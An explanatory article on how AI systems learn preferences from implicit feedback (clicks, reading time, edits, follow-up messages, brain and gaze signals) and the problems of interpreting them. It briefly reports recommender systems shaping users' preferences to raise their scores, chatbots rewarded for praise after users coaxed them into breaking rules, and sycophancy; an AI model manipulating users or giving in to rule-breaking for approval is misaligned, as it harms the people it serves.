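# Whose preferences an AI should serve when it learns from people's implicit reactions

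## What implicit feedback is and which questions it raises

Implicit feedback is any action or reaction that a computer system learns from, even though the person did not mean to teach the system. Examples include clicks, reading time, edits to a draft, puzzled follow-up messages and eye movements across a screen. Search engines and recommender systems (the software that picks the next video or news story for a user) have relied on such signals for decades. Developers of AI assistants now want to use them too, because an assistant that could learn from its user's reactions would not have to keep asking what the user wants.

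Suppose a reading assistant picks news articles for one person. Its log shows that she spends longer on alarming stories, about floods or failing banks, so it starts to offer more of them. She never asked for these stories, but she reads them too and doesn't complain.

She may linger because she values the warnings, but she may also dislike the stories and find it hard to look away, have a sister in the flood zone, or read dense articles slowly. According to *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (2024), many people regret the heated moral tone of online debate and engage with outrage anyway. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) offers a possible reason: clicks and views over-represent fast, emotional responses, so an algorithm trained on them learns more about a person's reactive side than their reflective side. The log holds only momentary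 reactions, which are what a person does or feels at the time of an output, before anyone knows its consequences. It does not hold endorsed preferences, which are those the person stands by on reflection.

Even a perfect reading of a user's mind would not settle whose preferences the assistant should serve. Developers can adapt the system to that user alone (personalisation) or combine many people's preferences into one target (aggregation). Her neighbours have some stake in this choice if, for example, she passes on every rumour about a failing bank.

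The assistant's choices may also change what she wants. After half a year of alarming news, she may feel uneasy without it, and her reading times will then correctly reflect that she prefers it. A preference shift is any change in what a person prefers, and preference shaping is a shift caused by a system's behaviour. The two are hard to tell apart from outside. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that when a recommender keeps retraining on new behaviour, its predictions may improve because it has learned about its users, because the users have changed, or because it has trained them to behave in ways that raise its score. Some shaping is harmless, and good teachers do it all the time. Manipulation is influence that is illegitimate because of how it works, for example because it is covert or exploits a weakness,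 though definitions vary.

### Reward, policy and reward model

Nothing in this story requires the assistant to want its reader alarmed. A training method that counts reading time as success is enough.

The method is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and adjusts itself to increase a number called the reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat with a target of 70°F. The thermostat can turn the heater on or off, and it receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that sets the probability of each possible action in each situation. At first the policy is random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds the thermostat shifts towards the actions that earned reward, until it heats a cold room and leaves a warm one alone.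 For the reading assistant, the situation is what the reader has opened so far, the action is the next article, and the reward might be the number of seconds she spends on it. The best policy is then the one that collects the most seconds, regardless of why she spends them.

Anyone can write down the thermostat's reward. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer or a well-chosen article, and this is the gap that a reward model fills: a model that learns to predict how people would judge or react to an output, so that its prediction can stand in for the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that the idea works on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one in which the system did better. The reward model assigned each clip a total reward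 R and adjusted its estimates until they fitted the picks, on the assumption that

P(person prefers A to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

When two clips have equal total predicted rewards, the predicted probability that a person prefers either one is 50%. If one clip leads by one point, the probability that the person prefers it is about 73%, and with a three-point lead it is about 95%. Meanwhile, the policy trained on the predicted rewards, and its new behaviour supplied new clips to compare. Each experiment with real people took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

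This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In Lambert's account, it has three steps for a language model: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Developers usually add a penalty to keep the model from moving too far from its starting point. None of these steps depends on where the human data came from, so a developer can replace the contractors' picks with hearts or reading times and use the same method.

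### From the explicit label to the unintended trace

Signals differ in how far the person meant them to inform the system. The contractors' picks are explicit labels, which are judgements people give on request so that a system can learn from them. Volunteered reactions come next on this scale. They are marks, such as a thumbs-up or heart, that users leave without being asked.

People also give implicit feedback through things they do for their own ends. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, by Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of an article on farming, receives a paragraph, and cuts it into terse bullet points before using it. The assistant can learn something about the user's taste from the edit, although the user only wanted a usable summary. Follow-up messages work in a similar way. *User Feedback in Human-LLM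 Dialogues* (2025) reports a turn-by-turn annotation of 109 real conversations with chatbots. Late in the longer conversations, more than half of the users' messages contained some feedback on what the model had said.

The least deliberate signals are traces that people leave without intending to. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded crowd workers' mouse positions and, through a webcam, their gaze about ten times a second while they read chatbot answers. Other researchers have used faces, and one car measured its passenger's brain signals. Even traces that seem easy to interpret can mislead. In the experiment behind *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), people tended to frown at bad events and nod at good ones. Smiles were common but not strongly associated with either, although several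 earlier studies had treated every smile as approval.

Authors disagree about where on this scale "implicit" begins. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, study the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can leave on an answer and call it an implicit signal. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, likewise count liking a post as implicit. But Gao and colleagues and Chang and colleagues class the thumbs-up as explicit, and Chang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Han and colleagues, apparently the one on hearts, as an example of explicit feedback. Authors also disagree about sharing. Oard and Kim, in *Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems*, count forwarding a message as implicit, whereas *Understanding WeChat User Preferences and "Wow" Diffusion* (2021) classes retweets as explicit.

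This is partly due to the usual definition, which combines several tests that can give different results. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) defines feedback as explicit if people express a judgement through a suitable interface and know that the system will treat it as one. Feedback is implicit if they are pursuing a task of their own, perhaps without knowing that the system learns from it. A heart passes the interface test, since the user has to hold a finger on the message and choose the symbol. It is doubtful whether the user also means it as a judgement. Han and colleagues observed that hearts cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and that users often leave one to end a chat on a warm note. Those users are saying goodbye and may not be thinking about grading the answer.

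Ordinary clicks can also be deliberate feedback. Li and colleagues interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and found that many try to influence the algorithm by swiping quickly past posts they dislike or opening posts to get more of the same kind. Li and colleagues call this "intentional implicit feedback". The log records the same swipe whether the user meant it as an instruction or was just bored, so the log alone doesn't show which signals were intentional. The term "volunteered reaction" at least distinguishes thumbs and hearts from contractors' labels and stray glances.

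### Why developers want implicit signals

Unprompted ratings are rare. *Mining Implicit Relevance Feedback from User Behavior for Web Question Answering* (2020) reports that users of one commercial web question-answering system clicked a feedback link fewer than 0.001% of the times an answer appeared. For chatbots, Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that 1–3% of users ever leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. According to Han and colleagues, about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot received a heart. These figures count different things (answers shown, users, messages), so they do not show a trend, but they do show that hearts are rare too. Meta could still use hearts because its chatbot has so much traffic that the team assembled a million training examples, a tenth of them with a heart. A smaller company would have to use a signal that every session produces, such as edits or reading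 time.

Developers can buy explicit labels instead, but they are expensive. Lambert describes a contract of roughly $500,000, delivered over about six weeks, as small, and expects buyers to throw out much of the early batches.

Annotators follow guidelines that the developer wrote, and Han and colleagues reasonably argue that the annotators' judgements may not match the goals and values of the people who use the product. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic problem. They argue that people often answer labelling questions without holding any real opinion, or make one up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Explicit labels are therefore an unreliable standard for judging other kinds of feedback. Hearts and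 reading times come from users rather than annotators, but the problem of interpreting them remains.

### Search engines and recommender systems

Developers of recommender systems dealt with much of this in the 1990s. In 1998 Oard and Kim observed that the effort of rating things puts people off, and asked whether behaviour could replace ratings. They sorted the relevant behaviours into examination (what people select, how long they read, what they buy), retention (what they save, print or delete) and reference (what they forward, reply to or quote). Two studies of Usenet, an online discussion network, had produced encouraging evidence that people spent longer on articles they rated highly. Oard and Kim also noted that a purchase, though an implicit signal, is extremely good evidence of what an item is worth to the buyer.

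Oard and Kim also saw that a designer has to choose whether to interpret behaviour before or after making predictions. A system can turn behaviour into estimated ratings and then predict ratings for new items, or it can predict the behaviour itself and then work out what that behaviour would be worth. They knew of only a simplified version of the second approach, a 1993 system that predicted reading times for new articles and looked for those with long times, assuming that longer is always better. The reading assistant with its alarming news rests on the same assumption.

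Four years later, Joachims's *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* argued for learning from clicks because users rarely give explicit feedback, while a search engine's logs are almost free. But a click does not show that a page is good. In data from about 1,400 queries per method on a university search engine, the average position of clicked links was nearly the same for three ranking methods (6.26, 6.18 and 6.04), although people judged the methods to differ substantially in quality. Users click the most promising links among those they see, and few scroll far.

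His remedy was to treat clicks as comparisons. Suppose a user clicks the links ranked 1, 3 and 7. If she read from the top down, she must have seen and skipped link 2 before clicking link 3, so she probably prefers 3 to 2. By the same reasoning, she prefers 7 to 2, 4, 5 and 6. Her click on link 1 yields no comparison because no link was above it. A ranking method trained on such pairs outperformed Google for a particular group of users after a couple of hundred examples. The inference depends on users reading from the top down and on the short summaries being informative enough to choose by.

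Recommender systems largely dropped ratings because, according to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), ratings were worse than past behaviour at predicting what users would do. This reason is a little circular, since testing how well a signal predicts behaviour favours past behaviour over anything people say about their own wishes.

### Revealed preference

The practice draws on an idea from economics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a person's own comparative evaluation, such as preferring X to Y. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences through choices, without reference to mental states. Preferences inferred from choices are called revealed preferences. Under the simplest rule, X is at least as good as Y for a person if she chooses X from a set of options that also contains Y. Joachims's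 method is close to this, but it also requires that she noticed Y.

Most economists did not fully accept Samuelson's view, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out objections that also apply to the reading assistant. Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A reader may open the flood story because she expects advice on evacuation, and find none. People also have preferences about things they never get to choose between. She might prefer a calmer public debate to the present one, but no click can express that. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* contrasts revealed preferences with considered ones, the choices people would make with adequate information, better options and enough self-control. Unlike a click, a glance or a frown is usually not a choice, so the economists' idea lends much less support to the signals at the far end of the scale.

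The lack of a reaction is just as hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that a satisfied user may not copy an answer. People often copy a good answer to a factual question for their records, but they rarely copy anything from open-ended chat, however pleased they are. A system that treats each uncopied answer as a failure will learn to undervalue conversation.

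The implicit-preference problem is that a system must infer people's unstated preferences from reactions that fit several different preferences equally well. More data of the same kind does not solve this, because each of those preferences predicts the same data. A mathematical proof shows that behaviour alone cannot identify the preferences behind it.

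## How a reaction becomes a training signal

Developers build systems that learn from people's reactions even though those reactions are ambiguous. A sensor or log records the reaction, a model turns the recording into a label or score, and a training method uses that to change the system's behaviour. An early experiment with a simulated car used all of these steps, and its published error rates are detailed enough to work out how much the car could learn about each passenger.

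### From brain signals to braking

Shih, Jangraw and colleagues (2017), in *Towards personalized human AI interaction*, wanted a self-driving car to slow down whenever its passenger saw something interesting, without the passenger pressing a button. Their data came from an earlier experiment in which people rode through a virtual city and counted objects of one category (grand pianos, in the paper's illustration). As each person looked at an object, the equipment recorded the brain's electrical activity through scalp electrodes (electroencephalography, or EEG), pupil width, and how long the eyes rested on the object.

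Brain activity, pupil width and gaze time can all change when something catches a person's attention. In what psychologists call the orienting response, the brain produces a wave known as the P300, the pupils widen, and the person may turn towards the object. The researchers took the EEG from 0.1 to 1 second after the eyes landed on an object and divided it into nine slices. They divided three seconds of pupil width into six. For each person, they trained a classifier to weight each slice and the gaze time so that objects in the category the person was counting scored higher than the rest. Objects that scored more than one standard deviation above the average were labelled "interesting".

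Brain recordings are noisy, and a passenger sees only some of the objects in a city, so the next step relied on pictures of the objects. A program linked all the objects by visual similarity, removed from the "interesting" set those that looked unlike the others, and added ones that looked more like them. If the set held five pianos and a chair, the program would probably remove the chair. The program then extended the labels to similar objects that the person had never seen. This saves many hours of recording, but it assumes that the things that interest a person look alike. That assumption is safe for someone counting pianos but would fail for a passenger who notices whatever looks out of place in a street.

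Finally, the researchers trained the car. It followed another vehicle that braked and accelerated at random, and it could speed up, slow down or hold its speed. Some of the alleys beside the road contained objects, with three uninteresting objects for every interesting one. The reward had two parts:

- For following distance, the car received +1 while it was between 5 and 60 metres behind the other vehicle and −10 if it left that range, which also ended the run.
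- For the passenger's interest, it received +3 when an object classed as interesting was in view and −1 when an object classed as uninteresting was in view.

The +3 and −1 match the mix of objects, since one interesting object offsets three uninteresting ones. The car learned through deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the total reward that will follow each possible action in each situation, counting later rewards for less. The car learns to pick the action with the highest estimate, called the Q-value. Slowing down near a piano keeps it in view for longer, which earns more reward as long as the vehicle ahead does not get too far away.

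The researchers ran this training for ten subjects, and the car adapted to the subject's labels in eight cases. On average, interesting objects stayed in view about 20% longer than uninteresting ones.

### What the error rates do to the reward

The car needed more hours of training than any passenger could have sat through, so Shih and colleagues replaced each passenger with two numbers. The hit rate is the share of interesting objects that the classifier labelled correctly, and the false-alarm rate is the share of uninteresting objects that it wrongly labelled interesting. Whenever an object came into view, the computer drew a random number and used these rates to decide whether the car received a reward of +3 or −1.

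This makes the expected reward easy to calculate. If an object has probability p of being classed as interesting, the car can expect

3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1.

For subject 1, the hit rate was 0.8343, so the expected reward near an interesting object was 4 × 0.8343 − 1, or about 2.34. The false-alarm rate was 0.0125, so the expected reward near an uninteresting object was −0.95. The table compares this subject with three others and leaves out the reward for following distance.

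| Subject | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Expected reward near an interesting object | Expected reward near an uninteresting object | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.4% | 1.3% | 2.34 | −0.95 | 3.29 |
| 10 | 62.5% | 2.7% | 1.50 | −0.89 | 2.39 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 95.0% | 2.93 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 100% | 99.1% | 3.00 | 2.96 | 0.04 |

The car adapted to every subject except 2 and 8, even though their hit rates were among the best in the study. It received almost as much reward near uninteresting objects as near interesting ones, so it could learn that being near objects was rewarded but almost nothing about what interested these two people. Subject 10 had the worst hit rate of all ten, but the car still adapted because the classifier rarely raised a false alarm. The difference in expected reward between interesting and uninteresting objects is always four times the gap between the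 hit rate and the false-alarm rate, so a high hit rate doesn't help if the false-alarm rate is just as high.

The classifier probably failed in this way because of how the researchers set its threshold. For each subject, they chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 score, which combines the hit rate with the share of "interesting" labels that are correct. When one object in four is interesting and the classifier cannot tell which, it gets its best F1 score by calling everything interesting. That score is 0.40, and Subject 8's was 0.4008.

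Even in the successful cases, the orienting response showed that people were paying attention to an object, not that they approved of it. The experimenters had assigned each person's "preferred" category, so people looked out for pianos because they had been asked to count them. Shih and colleagues note that the response also depends on how striking an object is and how much emotion it arouses. A passenger might well react strongly to a car crash without wanting a longer look at it.

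The car also had an easier task than a real car would. Its overhead map showed interesting and uninteresting objects at different brightnesses, so it only had to learn which brightness earned more reward.

The car never responded to a live passenger, because all the labels came from the earlier experiment. Shih and colleagues proposed having the car respond to passengers' reactions as they happened. They expected the classifier to become more accurate once the car slowed down for the right objects and passengers paid them more attention. But gaze time is one of the classifier's inputs. Slowing down beside an object gives the passenger more time to look at it, and the classifier may then count the longer look as evidence of interest.

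### Faces and blood flow

Cameras are more convenient than electrodes for recording reactions. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* describes an experiment in which 17 people watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so the researchers knew which events the viewers would welcome. Nobody told the viewers that their facial reactions would be used to train the system. A neural network learned to predict the type of event from facial movements and head motion shortly before and after it.

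In a live test with ten new viewers, the taxi updated its estimate of what each event was worth from their faces as it drove. It beat a randomly acting taxi in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven its final estimates would have led it to the best behaviour. People also found the faces hard to read. Six of the researchers watched the recordings with coloured patches over the objects and tried to rank the three events by value, but only one did clearly better than chance.

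Recent work has returned to brain signals with a more comfortable sensor, a headband that shines infrared light into the forehead and measures changes in blood flow. The technique is called functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS). In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), Santaniello, Russell and colleagues recorded 25 people as they watched or steered a simulated robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. They trained classifiers to predict from blood flow alone how well the robot or game character was doing. The average F1 score was 0.67 for two levels of performance, where guessing gives 0.50, and 0.46 for three levels, where guessing gives 0.33.

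Those scores are for people whose data had been used to train the classifier. For a new person, the average score across the six test conditions was about 0.49 with two levels and 0.29 with three, which is no better than guessing. When the researchers added a fifth of the new person's data to the training, the averages rose to about 0.55 and 0.41. A product using this method would need a calibration session with every user. It would also have to work out which event the user was reacting to, because blood flow lags behind events by five to seven seconds.

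In a follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used brain recordings from 21 people to help train a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube and put it down elsewhere. The robot learned about as well with the brain signal added to the reward as without it. Using the signal to choose which past attempts the robot trained on most helped a little, and using it to adjust the Q-values clearly helped. The gain shrank when they randomly flipped the classifier's outputs, which is good evidence that it came from the signal itself.

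But the classifier had learned to predict whether the robot's action was close to what a well-trained robot would have done, and Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that a viewer may have judged the action differently. So the robot learned from a noisy estimate of something the experimenters could already calculate. The experiments with the car and the taxi have the same weakness, because the researchers set the right answer themselves, by assigning a category or by paying for certain events. This let them measure a classifier's accuracy, but the experiments don't show whether the method can discover a preference that nobody knew in advance.

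### Mouse and gaze traces

Chatbot users differ in what they like, so nobody can set the right answer beforehand. Chang and colleagues therefore collected explicit labels alongside mouse and gaze recordings. Crowd workers picked topics they wanted to know more about and asked chatbots at least three questions about each. In about half of the tasks, they saw two answers side by side and chose the better one. The dataset covers 59 workers and 1,336 multi-turn question-and-answer sessions.

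Chang and colleagues then tried to predict the workers' choices in the 695 side-by-side comparisons. Models given only the questions and answers were right about 55% of the time, little better than chance. A classifier that also used the mouse and gaze data reached 64%, compared with 63% without the gaze data and 61% without the mouse data. Its most useful clues included how long a worker spent on each answer and how far down they read, since people tended to finish the answers they liked.

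The 64% may be slightly too high, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful clues using all the data, including the comparisons on which they later tested the classifier. With every clue included, the classifier scored 61%.

Chang and colleagues then trained eight small language models on these predictions using direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer in a pair and less likely to produce the rejected one. Another AI model scored the trained models' answers from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12, and training on predictions that also used mouse data raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze data reduced the gain to 0.19, although it had made the predictions more accurate. The researchers suspect that the training picked up noise in the webcam's gaze estimates.

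The workers' own choices raised the score by only 0.11, less than the predictions of those choices from mouse traces did. Chang and colleagues explain that each prediction comes with a degree of confidence, so the training can concentrate on the clear cases, while a worker's choice has no such measure. The explicit choices required a slightly different training method, so the comparison doesn't show that mouse traces are better than labels in general.

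The AI scores may also be unreliable. In a small check with 30 prompts and one of the eight models, human raters thought that training on text-based predictions had made the answers worse (−0.41) and that training with mouse and gaze data had made them better (+0.38). The AI judge gave both the same gain, 0.47. However, the human raters agreed only weakly with one another.

A more practical limitation is that this reward model can't score an answer until someone has moved a mouse over it, whereas an ordinary reward model can score thousands of new answers that nobody has seen. Every new round of training therefore requires more people to read more answers. Companies with many users could collect such traces cheaply, and Chang and colleagues warn that their results might encourage some to do so without consent.

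### Follow-up messages

Unlike a mouse trace, a follow-up message can show a developer what was wrong with an answer. A user who writes "Could you label the y-axis?" identifies both the problem and the fix. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* sorts such messages into praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake without correcting it, pointing out a mistake and correcting it, and asking for clarification.

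Finding these messages automatically is difficult. When GPT-4o-mini went through whole conversations, it found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

Praise turned out to be risky to reward. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and in one of the two collections of conversations, many came from users who were trying to get the chatbot to break its rules and praised it when it did. A model trained to seek praise could learn to give in to such users. The hearts Meta used to train its chatbot raise a similar concern.

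The researchers therefore concentrated on complaints. They asked a stronger model to answer the original request again, either from scratch or taking the user's complaint into account, and trained two smaller models on the results. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short test questions, using the complaints improved the score in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which contains longer and harder requests from real users, it lowered the score in all four, in the worst case from 51.7 to 31.8. One explanation the researchers consider is that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

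Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such feedback is more useful than these results suggest and that the usual tests are flawed. They planted errors in good answers. For example, they removed the condition from a database command so that it would delete all users instead of only the inactive ones. Then they asked a large and a small model to improve the damaged answers, with or without a simulated user's comment on the error. The large model fixed 86% of the errors without feedback and 96% with it, while the small model fixed 43% and 78%. With feedback from real conversations, the large model's rate rose from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%.

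They then took the cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong AI judge which of the two answers was better. On the real conversations, the judge picked the corrected answer in only 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. If AI judges often miss the correction, tests that depend on them will undervalue feedback.

The evidence is strongest for the planted errors, where human checks agreed well with the automatic verdicts on whether a model had fixed the problem. Agreement was weak on the real conversations. The experiment is also narrower than the earlier study. Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that a complaint helps a model repair the answer the user complained about, but not that training on complaints improves its answers to other questions, where the earlier study found mixed results.

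Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had to decide which complaints should count for everyone. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has given useful feedback, but the next person to ask may want meat. A model classified only 48% of the complaints as applicable to all future users who ask the same question. The researchers left the rest out of their tests, although they note that these complaints could be useful for personalisation.

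### Edits

An edit contains even more detail than a complaint because it shows text the user was willing to accept. CIPHER, a system by Gao and colleagues, turns edits into short descriptions of the user's taste. When a user changes a draft substantially, CIPHER prompts a language model to infer the preference that best explains the changes. It stores this description, for example "bullet points, brief", with a numerical summary of the document. When a similar document comes up, it adds the stored descriptions to the instructions for the new draft. The language model stays unchanged, and users can read and correct the descriptions.

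Gao and colleagues tested this on 200 summaries and 200 emails. GPT-4 played the user, with hidden preferences for each kind of document, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles and playful language for news stories meant for children. The researchers measured effort as the number of word fragments the user had to insert, delete or replace. Compared with a system that learned nothing, CIPHER reduced this total by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails.

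Two simpler systems, which learned a single preference for all documents, did worse on the summaries than the system that learned nothing. A preference for bullet points in one kind of document doesn't reliably predict what a user wants in another. CIPHER's summaries still needed about five times as much editing as those of a system that knew the hidden preferences. In a small test, seven people from the researchers' network preferred CIPHER's summaries to those of the best competing method in 73% of pairs, but they were judging quality, and the summaries weren't based on their own preferences.

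CIPHER uses edits to infer a written description of the user's preferences. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) instead uses edits to train the model itself, and describes three ways to learn from the same edit. A developer can train the model to imitate the edited text, to prefer the edited text to the original draft, or to write drafts that need less editing. The choice matters when users stop editing early. Someone in a hurry may fix the worst sentence and leave the rest, and a model that imitates the result will copy the remaining faults. If the developer uses the edit as a comparison, the model learns only that the new version is better than the old one.

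Their mathematical analysis assumes that users tend to edit towards better answers. In symbols,

q(B | A) / q(A | B) = π*(B) / π*(A).

Here q(B | A) is the probability that a user who receives answer A changes it into B, and π*(B) is the probability that the ideal policy would produce B. If the ideal policy is three times as likely to produce B as A, a user is three times as likely to change A into B as to change B into A. Under this assumption, edits follow the same kind of formula as the contractors' picks between video clips. Misra and colleagues prove that none of the three uses is always best. They suggest training a model for each use and then favouring the one whose answers users edit least.

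Edits are much harder to learn from when users know things the model was never told. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied clinicians' edits to notes that an AI system had drafted from conversations between doctors and patients. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one addition or change unsupported by the material the system had received. The clinician may have seen a new test result or spoken to a colleague. The edit can be correct, but a model that learns to imitate it learns to write down test results it has never seen.

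To measure the damage, Jeong and colleagues created realistic edits for a public collection of hospital records and trained three small models on them. The models' summaries became more like those written by doctors but less accurate. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. When the researchers undid the unsupported edits before training, the summaries kept most of their added resemblance to doctors' summaries, and the loss of accuracy largely disappeared. Experienced nurses also compared summaries for ten patients. In eight cases, they found the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on raw edits. The model trained on the filtered edits matched or beat the original in nine.

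Even a complete record of a person's edit may not reveal whether anyone else would want the same change. Jeong and colleagues also tried to separate edits that any clinician would want from edits that reflected one clinician's style, such as a liking for certain abbreviations. Their automatic sorter agreed with the experts in only 13 of 25 cases, and the experts were unanimous in only 16.

### A steering vector for each user

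CIPHER has to describe a preference in words, and some preferences are hard to describe. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, skip the description and work with the numbers inside the language model. As a model writes, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. UPSHIFT compares the hidden state for the first answer in a conversation with the hidden state for an answer given after the user has asked for changes. It averages the differences over many conversations with the same user:

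v = average of (hidden state after feedback − hidden state of the first answer).

When the user asks a new question, the system adds a small multiple of v to the model's hidden states as the model writes its answer. This pushes the answer in the direction the user has usually pushed earlier ones. If a user asks for shorter answers about taxes, football and gardening, the subjects should roughly cancel out in the average and the shortening should remain. The method doesn't require training the model further or including a record of past conversations in the prompt.

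Wang and colleagues tested UPSHIFT with 40 simulated users built from public LinkedIn profiles. A language model played each user in 60 conversations with a chatbot. Another model, which also saw the profile, then judged answers on ten new topics without knowing which ones had been steered. The best version of UPSHIFT raised the average Elo rating, a measure also used in chess, from 1364 to 1605 for a smaller model and from 1342 to 1592 for a larger one. Under the standard Elo formula, a lead of that size means winning about four in five comparisons.

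Much of this gain may have little to do with the individual user. Wang and colleagues also tried other users' vectors on five of the simulated users. The user's own vector did better by only 32 to 105 points, which corresponds to winning 55% to 65% of comparisons. If these figures are comparable with the overall gain of about 240 points, another user's vector provides more than half of the benefit. Many users may want the same improvements. However, reversing a user's vector made answers much worse, so its direction does matter.

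The method relies on what Wang and colleagues call the implicit-preference hypothesis, which holds that a user's requests for changes tend, on average, to make the answers more satisfying to that user, and that whatever recurs across conversations reflects a lasting preference. But requests can recur for other reasons. If the chatbot always starts with a long introduction, every user will keep asking it to get to the point, and the vector will encode the chatbot's fault as a user preference. A single vector also has trouble representing someone who wants brief answers at work and long ones at home, since the two requests may cancel out. Some users consistently push for more confidence than the facts allow, or for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. Wang and colleagues warn that a system should not follow such preferences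 unconditionally, even when doing so wins more comparisons.

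## Inferring a preference from a reaction

The systems in the previous section all depend on assumptions about how people's reactions reflect their preferences. Misra and colleagues, for example, assume that users' edits tend to improve answers. Researchers usually write such assumptions as a formula for how people choose, which makes it easier to see where an inference can go wrong.

### The choice model

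Suppose a person can pick one of several options, and option i is worth v_i to her. In the standard model, she picks it with a probability proportional to exp(βv_i):

P(i) = exp(βv_i) / Σ_j exp(βv_j),

where the sum covers all the options. The number β (beta) measures how reliably her choices follow value. If β is 0, she picks at random. The higher β is, the more often she picks the best option. With two options and a β of 1, this is the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for their contractors' picks.

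Suppose the reader of alarming news can open a story about a flood, worth 1 to her, or one about a museum, worth 0. If β is 2, she opens the flood story 88% of the time, because exp(2) / (exp(2) + 1) is 0.88. If β is 5, she almost never opens the museum story.

A learning system uses the model in reverse, looking for the values that make the observed choices most probable. When the behaviour consists of many steps, such as driving a route, researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. If the reader opens the flood story 88% of the time, β multiplied by the difference in value must be about 2. The difference could be 1 with a β of 2, or 2 with a β of 1, so these choices fit both a mild preference in a careful reader and a strong one in a careless reader. This ambiguity often doesn't matter for an assistant that serves only her, because she values the flood story more in either case.

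### Treating any reaction as a choice

The model needs a list of the options the person chose from, and most reactions don't come with one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan suggest in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) that a designer can usually supply the list by working out what else the person could have done and what robot behaviour each option stands for.

Switching a robot off can be treated as choosing that it stay where it is, and leaving it on as choosing that it carry on as planned. Suppose stopping is worth 0 to the person at the switch, and the robot's designer thinks carrying on is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 to her. With a β of 2, she would switch the robot off 12% of the time if carrying on were worth 1 and 88% of the time if it were worth −1. Once she does, the robot should assign an 88% probability to carrying on being worth −1. It can use this estimate the next time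 it is about to do the same thing.

The table shows how the method applies to other reactions.

| Reaction | What the person could have done instead | What the robot can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Picking one of two clips | Picked the other | The behaviour in the chosen clip is better |
| Pushing the robot's arm | Pushed it differently | The path adjusted to fit her push is better than the paths other pushes would have produced |
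| Saying "Avoid the rug" | Given another instruction | Paths that avoid the rug are better on average than those that other instructions allow |
| Punishing the robot | Rewarded it | The behaviour she expected is better than what the robot did |
| Keeping a carpet spotless | Walked on it | Going around the carpet is better |

Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how well it did compared with what they expected. Someone who expects very little may reward a clumsy attempt, and a robot that treats the reward as a measure of absolute performance will overestimate how good the attempt was.

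If several reactions are independent given the person's values, the designer can multiply their probabilities and learn from all of them together. The type of reaction is also informative. If someone chooses the off switch over a push or a spoken correction, that suggests she thought stopping the robot was more appropriate.

The method's weakness is that nobody observes the list of options. If the reader leaves the flood story open for four minutes, she may have chosen it over the museum story, or she may have gone to answer the door. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong list can lead to a worse inference, and they accept that the model won't fit every type of feedback. It seems a poor fit for the brain signals from the car experiment, since a passenger doesn't choose her brain's response to a piano from a list of possible responses.

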